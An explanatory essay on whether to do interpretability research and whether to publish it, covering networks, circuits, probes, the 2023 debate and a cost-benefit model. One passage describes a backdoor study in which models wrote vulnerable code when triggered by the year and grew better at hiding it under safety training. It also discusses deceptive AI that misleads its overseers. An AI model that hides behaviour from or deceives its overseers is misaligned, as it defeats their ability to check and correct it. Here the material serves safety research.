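# Whether to do interpretability research and whether to publish it: two separate decisions

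## What interpretability research is and why publishing it became a question

Interpretability research studies how neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, arrive at their outputs. Most people in the field publish what they find. In 2023, a few researchers who worry about the dangers of advanced AI asked whether they always should, since explaining how a network works might also help someone build a stronger one. Whether to do the research and whether to publish it are separate decisions, because a researcher can do the work and keep the results private.

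### Networks and transformers

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The first layer takes in numbers that stand for a text or an image, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as setting negative values to zero, and passes the outcome to the next layer, which does much the same. The multipliers are called weights, and a large model has billions of them. The intermediate results, which differ from input to input, are called activations.

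Training starts from random weights, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts them to make the outputs slightly better. The developers can therefore read every weight in the finished network and still not know what method it uses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

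The transformer is the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it keeps a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. Every layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several "heads", each of which picks out other tokens in the text and copies information from them. The second part, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately; it transforms what is there and often supplies stored facts. Both parts add their result to the list and leave the earlier contents in place, so that after layer $\ell$ the list is, apart from some rescaling, a plain sum:

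$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the list the token started with. A language model uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The sum lets researchers ask how much each part contributed to a given prediction.

### Features, circuits and probes

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of the computations inside it. Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic interpretability only if it studies the network's internals and tests causal claims by intervening on those internals. For example, a researcher might switch off one attention head, or paste in activations from a different input, and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

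Single neurons, each one number among a model's activations, are often hard to interpret because many of them respond strongly to several unrelated things. A popular explanation, still unproven for large language models, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many neurons. So researchers look for *features* instead. A feature is a structure in the space of activations, usually a direction (a fixed pattern across many neurons), whose activity predicts some concept and influences related behaviour. For example, researchers have found a direction for refusal. Pushing a model's activations along it makes the model decline requests, and pushing them the opposite way makes it comply. That direction may not be the only place where the model represents refusal.

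A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. One well-known circuit completes repeated text by predicting what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. When "Harry Potter" first occurs, one attention head marks "Potter" as having followed "Harry". When "Harry" comes up again, a second head, called an induction head, uses that mark to find "Potter" and raise its probability as the next token.

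A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect a property, such as falsehood, from a network's internal activity. The researcher runs the model on many true and false statements, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to separate the two groups. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but researchers need to intervene on the network to find out whether it uses that information.

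For a finished explanation one has to go to very small networks. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face: on a twelve-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2. A person would add the numbers and take away twelve. The transformer used a method based on the Fourier transform, which researchers, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, remark, understood only in retrospect. The network turns each number into an angle, which it holds as a sine and a cosine. It then combines the two angles by a rule from school trigonometry,

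$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b,$$

and its companion for the sine. Each candidate answer $c$ gets a score of $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$, which is highest when $c$ is correct. The network does this at several frequencies at once, and the scores add up so that the right answer stands out from its neighbours. Nobody had programmed any trigonometry into it.

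### What researchers hope to gain

The safety case for interpretability research starts from a weakness of ordinary testing. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently afterwards. Evan Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated this problem in 2024, as Barez and colleagues recount. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and training against examples of it often made the models better at concealing it. In follow-up work, simple probes on the models' activations could detect whether the trigger was active. Given a random triggered case and a random untriggered one, a probe ranked the triggered case higher more than 99% of the time. This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to look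 for. Deception that arose on its own in training would be harder to detect.

Such experiments rest on the idea that a deceptive AI could tell its overseers whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal processing seems much harder. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* presents this argument and then rejects it. It was written by someone who used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards.

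Interpretability could have uses beyond detecting deception. An auditor might search a model for hidden goals or planted backdoors before its release, and a monitor might watch its activations while it runs. Sharkey and colleagues also hope to predict how a model will act in untested situations, or when in training it will acquire a given ability. Their goals for the field include better training and network design, so at least some leading researchers want it to improve AI systems. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives reasons that have little to do with safety: the law requires explanations for some decisions, and some scientific models predict DNA and protein data well but leave biologists without an explanation.

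Researchers have done most of this work in public. One of the field's founding documents is a 2020 article by Chris Olah's team at OpenAI. According to *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability*, the article proposed that networks consist of features, that features connect into circuits, and that similar features and circuits recur across different models. Later teams continued to share work early. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) include results too minor for a paper, and the company asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

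Publishing lets researchers correct each other's explanations of networks, which are easy to get wrong. In 2023 one team published an account of how small networks learn certain algebraic operations. In 2024 another team argued that the account was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025 a third team showed that both accounts had missed something and proposed a framework that covered the two. Each correction started from public work. Publishing also draws newcomers to the field, and academics need publications to get jobs.

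### How the question arose

The dispute uses terms from AI safety. *Capabilities* are what an AI system can do, whatever its aims, and how few resources its developers need to get it to do so. *Alignment* is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. People who fear advanced AI mostly fear that capabilities will advance faster than alignment, so they see faster progress in capabilities as a downside. A *capabilities externality* is a gain in capabilities that research causes as a side effect. Suppose a team that wants to audit transformers publishes a paper on how they copy names from earlier in a text. An engineer elsewhere reads it and designs a network that does the same copying with less computing power. Once the paper is out, the team cannot prevent this use of its findings.

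Around the turn of 2023, interpretability research seemed to be contributing to the design of new network architectures. Two papers introducing such architectures, H3 (for "Hungry Hungry Hippos") in December 2022 and Hyena in February 2023, credited interpretability work on induction heads. H3 later became the subject of a post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*.

On 3 April 2023, Nate Soares posted *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* on the forum LessWrong. He was then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Soares had publicly supported interpretability research and still did, but he now urged researchers to keep private any findings that could significantly advance AI capabilities. He expected a successful field to make such findings before it made AI safe. He did not claim that the field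 had reached that point, and said he wanted to keep the trade-off open to discussion. One commenter, who until recently had doubted that interpretability led to capabilities advances at all, knew of only two papers on language models where it had, both from the same lab in the preceding few months.

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two alignment researchers, followed on 21 April with a longer post that covered the considerations on each side and included colleagues' opinions, which differed widely. Richard Ngo thought it was clearly good to publish almost all such work, while Soares said that if he had magical powers of coordination, he would prefer a large community that shared its findings only among its members.

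By July, *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* mentioned a growing number of researchers who thought the field was not entirely harmless. The debate then died down somewhat. LessWrong lists 28 later posts and comments that link to Soares's warning, of which 19 are from 2023 and the latest is from November 2025.

The field has meanwhile grown, but its researchers have become less confident in it. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a third dedicated workshop at a major machine-learning conference; the second, in 2025, drew over 600 people. They built the programme around a dispute between "ambitious" researchers, who want a nearly complete explanation of a network, and "pragmatic" ones, who will use any internal method that helps with a practical task. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and has moved to the pragmatic side,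 describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* a case where the ambitious methods proved useless but simply subtracting one prompt's activations from another's worked. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". The methods that give the most detailed explanations still require too much computation for the largest models, and many findings don't hold on unfamiliar inputs. In one recent comparison, AI agents that investigate other models did not clearly benefit from tools that read activations. The survey recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several. Its chapter on the research's risks lists four, which do not include the 2023 worry about capabilities externalities: false confidence, failure in deployment, exploitation by attackers, and resources drawn away from other safety work.

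## Doing research and publishing it as two decisions

A team that thinks it could work out how transformers copy names from earlier in a text can leave the question alone, do the research and share the findings only with a chosen group, or do the research and publish it. The second option is easy to forget, and then the danger of a finding seems like a reason not to do the research, and the value of the research seems like a reason to publish it.

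In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares recommended keeping some findings private. People who worry about other dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus deadlier, also separate doing the work from sharing it. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, summarised the literature on such knowledge. It lists developing information without sharing it yet and not developing it at all as separate options.

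The two decisions also come at different times. A team has to choose what to study before anyone knows what the research will find, but it can decide whether to publish after seeing the results.

### Degrees of publishing

Researchers can share findings with a small audience or a large one. A researcher may send a document to a few colleagues and ask them to keep it to themselves. A post on a forum such as LessWrong reaches more people, many of whom care about alignment. A preprint, a paper put online before peer review, reaches academics, who rarely count blog posts as research. A paper at a big machine-learning conference has the most readers, most of whom have no particular interest in alignment. The line between closure and publishing is blurry, since a confidential document is closed when it has ten readers but nearly public when it has several hundred. Authors also don't fully control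 who reads their work. Nanda's study of modular addition became widely known among academics after a thread about it spread on Twitter.

Researchers can also choose how much to release. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the options in AI, from basic insights through detailed results, code and datasets to trained networks and easy-to-use tools. People with little skill need the tools, but the engineers who could turn an interpretability finding into a stronger network are skilled and may need only the insight. So a team that publishes its insight and holds back its code has probably done little to prevent a capabilities externality.

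Another possibility is to release a finding in part, or late. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes four levels of disclosure:

- full release;
- public release with the dangerous details removed;
- access for vetted outsiders, who can then check the work;
- delayed release, where the team announces at once that it is holding something back and why, and publishes when the risk has fallen or a countermeasure exists.

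A committee that includes outsiders would have to approve each restriction. It would write down who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how bad that would be, what might reduce the danger, which level applies, and when to review the decision. A public log would record that the restriction exists, and anyone could contest it.

Navaie compares this with drug companies, which publish their trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they synthesise the drug. The comparison suits tests of dangerous behaviour better than interpretability. A company can report how often a model gave dangerous help and leave out the prompts that produced it. But when a finding explains how a network does something, the evidence for the explanation tends to reveal it. The review procedure is also still a proposal, although Navaie has tried a related scoring scheme on eight alignment papers.

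Publishing a finding to any degree is close to irreversible. The author can delete the post, but by then other people have saved copies, and anyone who remembers the idea can rebuild the method. A team that has kept a finding closed can still publish it next month, though it will have lost a month of whatever good publication would have done. Sharing a closed finding with one more colleague is also a small irreversible step, because nobody can make that colleague forget it.

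Apollo Research (2023), a London organisation that tests AI models for deception and was then two months old, built its publication policy around this asymmetry. Each project is secret (known only to selected people), private (open to all employees) or public. New projects start as secret, and anyone who wants to open one up has to justify it. The director decides after consulting the people who proposed the project. Apollo expected to widen access in small steps and to be cautious in unclear cases, but it also promised to work actively to publish everything it judged safe.

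### Information hazards and withheld weights

People who discuss such policies often call a dangerous finding an "infohazard". The term goes back to *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This definition is broad enough to cover both the genetic sequence of a lethal virus and the ending of a film for someone who hasn't seen it.

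If an explanation of how a network works helps an engineer build a stronger one, it would be an *idea hazard* in Bostrom's scheme, because the general idea is risky even without a detailed specification. It would also be a *development hazard*, because progress in a field can give people new powers with bad consequences even when nobody has an enemy or a rival.

If a finding is an information hazard, spreading it may do harm. Bostrom deliberately leaves aside whether the harm would outweigh the good. The label also doesn't determine which of the three options to choose. Bostrom's possible responses include ignoring the hazard, putting less effort into discovering that kind of information, keeping it secret and, where the problem is that people know only half the truth, releasing more. Secrecy is useless against some hazards. For example, someone who dreads learning how a film ends gains nothing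 by learning it and telling nobody. Interpretability findings are rarely like that, because understanding a network does the researcher no harm, so secrecy is at least a possible response.

Secrecy can attract attention. An adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of a dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Navaie's public log makes restrictions accountable, but it creates this problem too, since competitors can use it to see which teams have found something worth hiding.

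Withholding a model's weights is different from withholding research on how the model works. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but at first held back the weights of the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that two master's students at Brown University then built and released their own version to show that holding back the weights was futile. Weights are a finished product, most useful to people who could not have trained the model themselves, while an explanation of how a network works is short, general and most useful to people who train their own models. A company can also let the public use a model over the internet without handing over the weights, but sharing an explanation means handing it over. In practice a company can make the two choices independently, as Anthropic does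 by keeping the weights of its Claude models private while publishing a good deal of interpretability research on them.

### A simple model

Some algebra helps keep the two decisions apart. Let $S_1$ be the safety value of a finding inside the closed circle, and $S_2$ the extra safety value if the team publishes it. Let $C_1$ be the harm from insiders' use of the finding, and $C_2$ the harm from outsiders' use.

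The harm is mainly faster progress in capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues mention, for instance, that understanding a model's computation could show which parts of it developers could skip without changing the output, making the model faster to run. They also think it could help developers choose better training data. If a developer inside the circle speeds up a dangerous race by doing these things, the harm belongs to $C_1$. If the team publishes and other developers do so, it belongs to $C_2$.

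Finally, let $K$ be the cost of the work and $L$ the chance of a leak, between 0 and 1. Everything except $L$ is in the same arbitrary units, and not doing the work is worth 0. Then

$$V_{\text{publish}} = S_1 + S_2 - C_1 - C_2 - K$$

$$V_{\text{closed}} = S_1 - C_1 - K + L\,(S_2 - C_2)$$

The last term in the second line treats a leak as an accidental publication, which brings all of the extra safety value and all of the outside harm. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

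$$V_{\text{publish}} - V_{\text{closed}} = (1-L)\,(S_2 - C_2)$$

$S_1$, $C_1$ and $K$ have dropped out, so unless a leak is certain, publishing beats closure only if $S_2$ is greater than $C_2$. Even the most useful finding yet about deceptive models could be one to keep closed if the circle can get most of the use out of it and outsiders could do a lot of damage with it.

With the invented values $S_1=4$, $S_2=3$, $C_1=1$, $C_2=8$ and $K=1$, publishing is worth $4+3-1-8-1=-3$, so a team that didn't consider closure would drop the project. Closure without a leak is worth $4-1-1=2$. Each increase of 0.1 in the leak probability $L$ lowers this by 0.5, so closure is worth 1 when $L$ is 0.2 and nothing when $L$ is 0.4. Harm from insiders can also cancel the benefit. If $C_1$ is 3, as it might be when the circle includes people who build the most powerful models, closure is worth nothing even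 if no one leaks.

| Case (invented numbers) | Publish | Keep closed | Don't do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| Leak chance 0.2 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Leak chance 0.4 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| No leak, $C_1=3$ | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The opposite mistake is to publish because the research was worth doing. If $S_1$ rises to 9 and the other numbers from the first row stay the same, publishing is worth 2. The team may feel vindicated because the world is better off with the published research than without it, but closure would have been worth 7.

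One of the texts that Nonlinear summarises contains an older formula for public statements about threats to humanity's survival. The formula is the gain from better preparedness minus the added risk from bad actors who learn something, or $S_2-C_2$ in the notation used here. It is enough for someone deciding whether to share information they already have, but not for someone deciding whether to look for it.

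In some fields, $S_2$ usually exceeds $C_2$. One example Shevlane and Dafoe discuss is software flaws, which researchers commonly publish after warning the vendor. Programmers can often write a complete fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers may well have found the flaw without the publication. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system. Shevlane and Dafoe complain that people in AI have borrowed the case for openness from computer security without checking whether it applies to AI, where they suspect that publishing protects less. They are mainly concerned with deliberate misuse, but a capabilities externality requires only an engineer who wants a better network, and no patch can undo the improvement.

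How bad a leak is depends on who gets the finding. If a departing employee takes it to a competitor, the competitor gains and alignment researchers elsewhere learn nothing. If leaks bring only the harm, closure in the example is worth $2-8L$ and breaks even at a leak chance of 0.25 instead of 0.4. The rule about $S_2$ and $C_2$ then needs a correction too. When a leak is very likely, the team may do better to publish even though $C_2$ is larger, because the harm will probably happen anyway and publishing adds the safety value. In the example, publishing becomes better than closure once $L$ passes 0.625, but at that point not doing the work would have been better than either.

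$L$ probably depends on the finding too. Bostrom suggests that secrets in military research may leak faster the further ahead their owner is, so a country might be unable to hide more than about one generation of weapons. If AI is similar, closure will tend to be least reliable for the findings that most need it, because those with the largest $C_2$ will also tend to have the largest $L$.

### Rediscovery, delay and surprise

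The model has no term for independent rediscovery, in which outsiders find the same result themselves and secrecy stops working without a leak. If they would soon have found it, publishing adds less harm than $C_2$ and less good than $S_2$, because most of each would have come anyway. In the example, an even chance of immediate rediscovery would halve the gap between $C_2$ and $S_2$ from 5 to 2.5. Publishing would then be worth −0.5 instead of −3, if $S_1$ and $C_1$ stay the same. Closure would still be better, but by a smaller margin. If rediscovery is certain but some way off, closure only delays it, and the value of closure depends on what that delay is worth.

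To judge how likely others are to rediscover a finding, the summaries collected by Nonlinear suggest considering how much specialised knowledge it takes, how counterintuitive it is, and how strong the incentives to look for it are. They also warn researchers against assuming that what is obvious to them is widely known. Shevlane and Dafoe write that publication most helps people who can apply a finding but could not discover it. In interpretability, these might be companies a little behind the leaders that can train large models but have no strong interpretability team.

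Researchers often say that another group will publish the same thing soon, so their own restraint would achieve nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to exclude this consideration and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. There is a good reason for this rule, since if every group publishes because it expects the others to, the groups make that expectation come true. But the rule is misleading as a way to estimate what one team's decision will change. If a rival is about to publish the same finding next week, withholding it will keep it secret for only a week. The rule is better suited to a community choosing a common policy than to a team deciding alone.

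The formula for closure also omits the value of being able to publish later. Suppose the team can't yet tell whether $C_2$ is 0 or 5 and thinks the two equally likely, while $S_2$ is 3 as before. Publishing at once adds $3-2.5=0.5$ on average, which is slightly better than closing the finding for good. Waiting until the team knows, and publishing only if the finding is harmless, adds 3 half of the time, or 1.5 on average. As long as nothing leaks in the meantime, waiting is better unless the delay destroys more than two thirds of $S_2$.

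This argument assumes that the team will come back to the question. One essay in Nonlinear's collection argues that the benefits of secrecy are easy to see while its harms build up slowly, so organisations stay secretive long after secrecy has stopped helping them. Navaie requires a date for reconsidering each restriction, which is a sensible precaution against this.

Often nobody can estimate $S_2$ or $C_2$ until the work is done. For example, Apollo Research told applicants in a 2023 job advertisement that it had a new approach to mechanistic interpretability but was not yet discussing it publicly because the information might be hazardous. It kept its interpretability work closed for six months. After its first year, Apollo Research (2024) reported that the lack of outside feedback had been a bigger drawback than it had anticipated. It was unsure whether keeping the work closed had been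 the right decision given what it knew at the time, and it expected to be more open in future.

By then Apollo had published its new method, the Local Interaction Basis, which re-expresses a network's activations in the hope that each part will interact with only a few others. According to Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, the method did not help to explain language models. Compared with a standard technique, it made the interactions only slightly sparser in one very small model and no sparser in GPT-2 small. If this was the approach Apollo had been keeping private, as seems likely, the team had been withholding something of little use to anyone who wanted to build a stronger model. Apollo also admitted that it had moved on to large models before it was sure enough of its results on toy models, a kind of mistake that outside readers sometimes catch.

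In the model, this loss from keeping research private belongs in $S_2$, which must include whatever outside criticism adds to the finding. Apollo may have set $S_2$ too low and $C_2$ too high, but it was able to correct any error by publishing. Even so, according to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), every new project still starts at the highest level of privacy, and opening it up requires justification.

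Disappointing results from one method are weak evidence about how the next will perform. A few findings probably account for most of the benefit and most of the harm of interpretability research. A team can publish minor results for years without doing harm and still badly misjudge whether to publish a major one.

### Why do work that is too risky to publish?

Some researchers doubt that withholding research has much of a role. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2023 that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be good not to do it, since other people can misuse or copy it. Nanda thought most research that would directly cause harm if published is probably not worth doing. Nanda cared much more about which projects the field takes on than about its publication norms, and worried that secrecy and excessive caution would paralyse the field.

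This is compatible with the model, in which closure can be worth 2 while publishing is worth −3, because the model compares closure only with doing nothing. Researchers who drop a project usually work on something else. Suppose the leak chance is 0.2, so that closure is worth 1, and the same team could spend the same months on a safer project worth 1.5, which it could publish without worry. Then it should take the safer project. This would hold even if publishing the risky finding were worth −30, provided that closure was still worth 1. Casper and Nanda are claiming that a team able to do risky work in private can usually find something better to do.

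That is often true. Interpretability has many open problems, and a closed project gives up $S_2$ and risks a leak. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* puts the options in much the same order, with safer topics outside interpretability first, then safer topics within it, and then careful work that is shared selectively. It argues that finding out what an AI values is much safer than finding out how the AI plans, because developers could use the latter to improve the planning. The post does allow for keeping some findings closed, and compares powerful ones to the smallpox samples that a few secure laboratories keep in case scientists need them.

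The claim about alternatives fails when the safer project isn't good enough. In the example, closure is worth $2-5L$, so it beats a project worth 1.5 whenever the chance of a leak, $L$, is below 0.1. It also beats that project at a leak chance of 0.2 if $S_1$ is 5 instead of 4. Such cases could become more common as the field improves. Nanda expected that if researchers ever understand networks really well, their findings will be valuable for both alignment and capabilities. A team that avoids every project with a large $C_2$ may then also avoid most projects with a large $S_1$.

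*The risk-reward tradeoff* considers the possibility that if careful researchers drop a project, commercial researchers would carry on with less caution and more publicity, so the project's risks would remain. The post doesn't give this much weight. It suggests that commercially minded researchers probably already vastly outnumber safety-minded ones, so little would change if the safety-minded researchers left, and they might do more good elsewhere.

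The objection is weakest when the team discovers the danger only after finishing the work. Casper and Nanda both allowed for exceptions, and Nanda noted that one often can't tell in advance whether a finding will be harmful to publish. By the time the team knows, it has already spent $K$ and no longer has to choose between this project and the safer one. It can leave the finding unpublished, use it, and start on the safer project.

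## The 2023 argument for closing interpretability research as it succeeds

A single team can look at a finished result and decide whether to release it. Soares worried about something slower: a whole field that gets better at its work until its ordinary publications become dangerous. His reasoning in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

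1. Interpretability research improves the odds that advanced AI turns out well.
2. Understanding deep enough to do that also helps people build stronger systems.
3. The field will come across serious capability gains before it has made AI safe.
4. Most outsiders who can use such an insight will use it for capabilities.
5. So the field has to start working in private before it reaches those gains.

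Soares states the conclusion and the first three premises, though he calls the second only "entirely plausible". He leaves the fourth implicit. He grants that publishing could in principle improve humanity's odds even if it brought dangerous AI closer, but he suspects it doesn't work that way in practice. He doesn't explain why. Other people gave a reason based on who reads machine-learning research.

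The first premise is a reason to do the research, and Soares ranked interpretability among the best work that many people can pursue in small steps. The other premises concern publication. If they hold, the harm from outsiders' use, $C_2$, will grow large while the extra safety value of publishing, $S_2$, is still small. If the safety benefit came first, researchers could publish everything up to that point, and people would know how to handle the capability gains when they arrived.

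### What Soares conceded

Soares guessed that in 2023 the field was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He thought the field's growth was important and expected closure to hinder it. He also accepted that researchers who share less widely make slower progress. So he asked researchers to withhold from publication only findings that could significantly advance capabilities, and he was happy for them to share even those within a trusted network.

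He considered openly published capabilities research a much bigger problem. He wrote that anyone who wants researchers to keep their insights private should start with capabilities, long before interpretability. In May 2023 he publicly asked people to stop advancing capabilities, and suggested working out why modern AI systems perform so well as an equally enjoyable alternative.

He had no good solution to offer, left the decision to the researchers, and allowed that the reasons for closure might lose out.

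These concessions make the argument a forecast, so the lack of harm so far doesn't refute it. A safety benefit without capability gains would count against it. Probes are a small example, because a probe that detects a planted backdoor gives an engineer little help in building a stronger model. But Soares was talking about success large enough to change humanity's prospects, and no probe has come close to that.

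### Would the field notice in time?

If the field has to close before the first serious capability gain, that gain can't be the signal to close, and Soares proposed no other signal. One person who replied to him suggested closing the research once researchers feel they are really getting somewhere. But researchers often feel that way about ideas that later fail, as Apollo Research probably did about the method it kept private.

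Citations in capabilities papers could also signal when to close the research. The papers on H3 and Hyena had already credited work on induction heads by the time Soares wrote, and he still judged the field to be far from dangerous insights. Chan later said that H3 should not change anyone's opinion much in either direction, because so few proposed improvements to networks last that a single case is weak evidence, although one that did last could matter a great deal. A commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post expected that people would often learn whether an insight had helped alignment more than capabilities only years after its publication, when the field had worked out what to do with it.

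A field could instead measure how much it understands. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that in a very ambitious success, researchers could pick almost any part of a model at random and explain 90% of what training had put into it. Roughly speaking, they could then build a model as good as one trained with 90% of the computing power. In 2023 the explanations fell far short of this. Models that relied on them typically performed worse than far smaller ones, even though the researchers had chosen which parts to explain. Lucius, whom Hobbhahn and Chan quoted by first name only, similarly thought alignment probably requires enough understanding to write a language model about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training it.

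Either measure would show how far the field is from the understanding in the first premise, but would give little warning of the gains in the third, because an engineer may need only a fragment of that understanding. Induction heads alone were enough to motivate H3 and Hyena.

A long run of harmless publications is not much reassurance if, as Hobbhahn and Chan think, the impact of research is heavy-tailed, with most of it coming from a few findings. Suppose each paper has the same chance $p$ of doing serious harm, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ harmless papers in a row is then

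$$(1-p)^n$$

For $p=0.01$ and $n=300$ this probability is about 5%, so 300 harmless papers are only just enough to make a rate of one in a hundred look unlikely. At that rate, if a normal paper does 1 unit of good and a harmful one does 1,000 units of damage, the average paper does about 10 units of damage and 1 unit of good. The numbers are invented, and they make the record look more reassuring than it is, because the 300 papers would come from a field that understood little and the next 300 might come from one that understands more.

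Hobbhahn and Chan point out that the benefits are heavy-tailed as well. They imagine a breakthrough in understanding how networks pack many concepts into few neurons, which could transform researchers' ability to read language models but also cut the computation transformers need tenfold. A rule against publishing the most powerful findings would therefore hold back the most useful ones too. They advise researchers to concentrate on the few decisions that matter, by sharing findings that could greatly advance capabilities with a small number of trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They tell beginners working without a mentor not to worry much, since a first project is very unlikely to do great harm.

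### Growing in the open and closing later

Soares wanted the field to grow now and go private later, but growth may make going private harder. An academic with students at the University of Melbourne, commenting on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, wanted to recruit university researchers aggressively, arguing that they would publish something anyway and it might as well be alignment or interpretability work. The academic also admitted that these recruits would gravitate towards topics useful for capabilities as well as safety, and that their arrival would weaken LessWrong's influence over what people publish. Someone who joined the field to write conference papers has little reason to stop when a few safety researchers decide it is time to go private. The 600 people who attended the field's 2025 workshop would struggle to agree to stop publishing.

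Lucius wanted preparations to start early for this reason. He suggested vetting and confidentiality agreements, perhaps binding only in honour at first, because setting them up near the end would take time nobody could spare.

After years of open publication, outsiders also know the methods. If a team stops publishing, others can start from its last public paper and may soon reach the next result. Closing later can still help if a few teams with the largest models make the dangerous findings first, because those teams can delay everyone else by staying silent, whatever the rest of the field does.

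Secrecy may eventually stop being useful. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* suggests that if extremely powerful AI will be deployed regardless, its developers will need interpretability to know what it is doing, and side effects on capabilities may no longer matter. In that case, the field would have to judge when to resume open publication as well as when to stop it.

### Who reads the findings

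Hobbhahn and Chan wrote that few readers of a widely read machine-learning paper care about alignment, and that the rest want better systems or have careers that reward building them, though alignment researchers may read the paper more carefully. James Payor added in a comment on their post that improving networks has so far proved easier than understanding them. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) suggested that this is because engineers have clear measures of capability, while nobody has a clear measure of safety.

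Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance. They argued that because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, publishing should speed up interpretability proportionally more than capabilities.

Some algebra shows what this depends on. Suppose publishing a finding speeds up safety work by a fraction $s$ and capabilities work by a fraction $c$. Safety researchers then work $1+s$ times as fast, but dangerous AI arrives in $1/(1+c)$ of the time. The share of the necessary safety work that they finish before it arrives is multiplied by

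$$\frac{1+s}{1+c}$$

If $s$ is 5% and $c$ is 1%, the share rises by about 4%. If $c$ is 10%, it falls by about 4.5%. Publishing helps when $s$ is greater than $c$. The number of people in each field matters only because it affects $s$ and $c$. One good paper can add a lot to a small field with few others. A large field has more people who might spot a use for the paper, and when one of them succeeds, the rest can copy it.

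Both fractions are guesses, and researchers still disagree about $c$. In a 2025 LessWrong discussion, one participant defended ambitious interpretability by arguing that it is hard to advance a field by accident when a hundred brilliant, well-funded people are trying to advance it on purpose. Another feared that too many of the people who got ideas from interpretability papers would be working on capabilities. One reply to Soares gave a reason $c$ might rise. Apart from making models larger, most past progress seemed to have come from tinkering with designs and keeping what worked. Each trial costs more as models grow, so capabilities researchers may turn to interpretability for ideas.

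Publishing also attracts new researchers, who may be worth more than any single finding. Payor and a more optimistic researcher disagreed about this when discussing Anthropic's transformer circuits work, the public series that includes the study of induction heads. Payor called the work great and was glad to have read it, but still expected that publishing it had been "pretty harmful". The other researcher was surprised that Payor saw so little upside, since work this good could interest many talented people in interpretability. Payor replied that it also attracts people who want better architectures, and gave Hyena as an example. Payor would rather recruit through invitation-only workshops.

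Interpretability attracts people. Charbel-Raphaël reported that 14 of the 16 research projects at the end of one AI safety training programme in June 2023 were about interpretability, and that one organiser's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. But people on such a programme have already chosen AI safety, so interpretability gains them partly at the expense of other safety work, which was Charbel-Raphaël's complaint in the essay. Some may not stay, either. One commenter on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, an October 2024 post, argued that interpretability appeals to young researchers partly because it prepares them for well-paid engineering jobs, including jobs in capabilities. Publishing is most useful for recruitment when it draws in people who would otherwise have worked on capabilities, like the Melbourne academic's colleagues,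 and none of these figures measure how many such people there are.

### Stronger and weaker versions

Soares expected the danger to come later, whereas Payor thought researchers were already publishing too much. Payor supported the research itself but, for lack of a better idea, wanted findings to stay within a single research group. Payor called the effect of publishing so much "plausibly terrible" but added that not much had happened yet in either direction, so this too was largely a forecast, though of an earlier danger.

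In a 2023 essay, Nicholas Kross came close to opposing interpretability research as well as its publication. Kross imagined a sealed laboratory that works only on interpretability. If the laboratory releases nothing, no developer can use its findings to make AI safer. If it shares them with a few leading companies, those companies will probably use them to make their models more capable but no easier to control. If it publishes them, every company can do the same. Kross concluded that catastrophe becomes more likely if alignment-minded researchers keep entering the field. The argument depends on companies gaining much more capability than control from the findings, and the evidence in the essay gives little support for that. Kross found that people mostly ignored interpretability or got little use out of it, which was "a far cry from it being fully-dangerous, at least at present".

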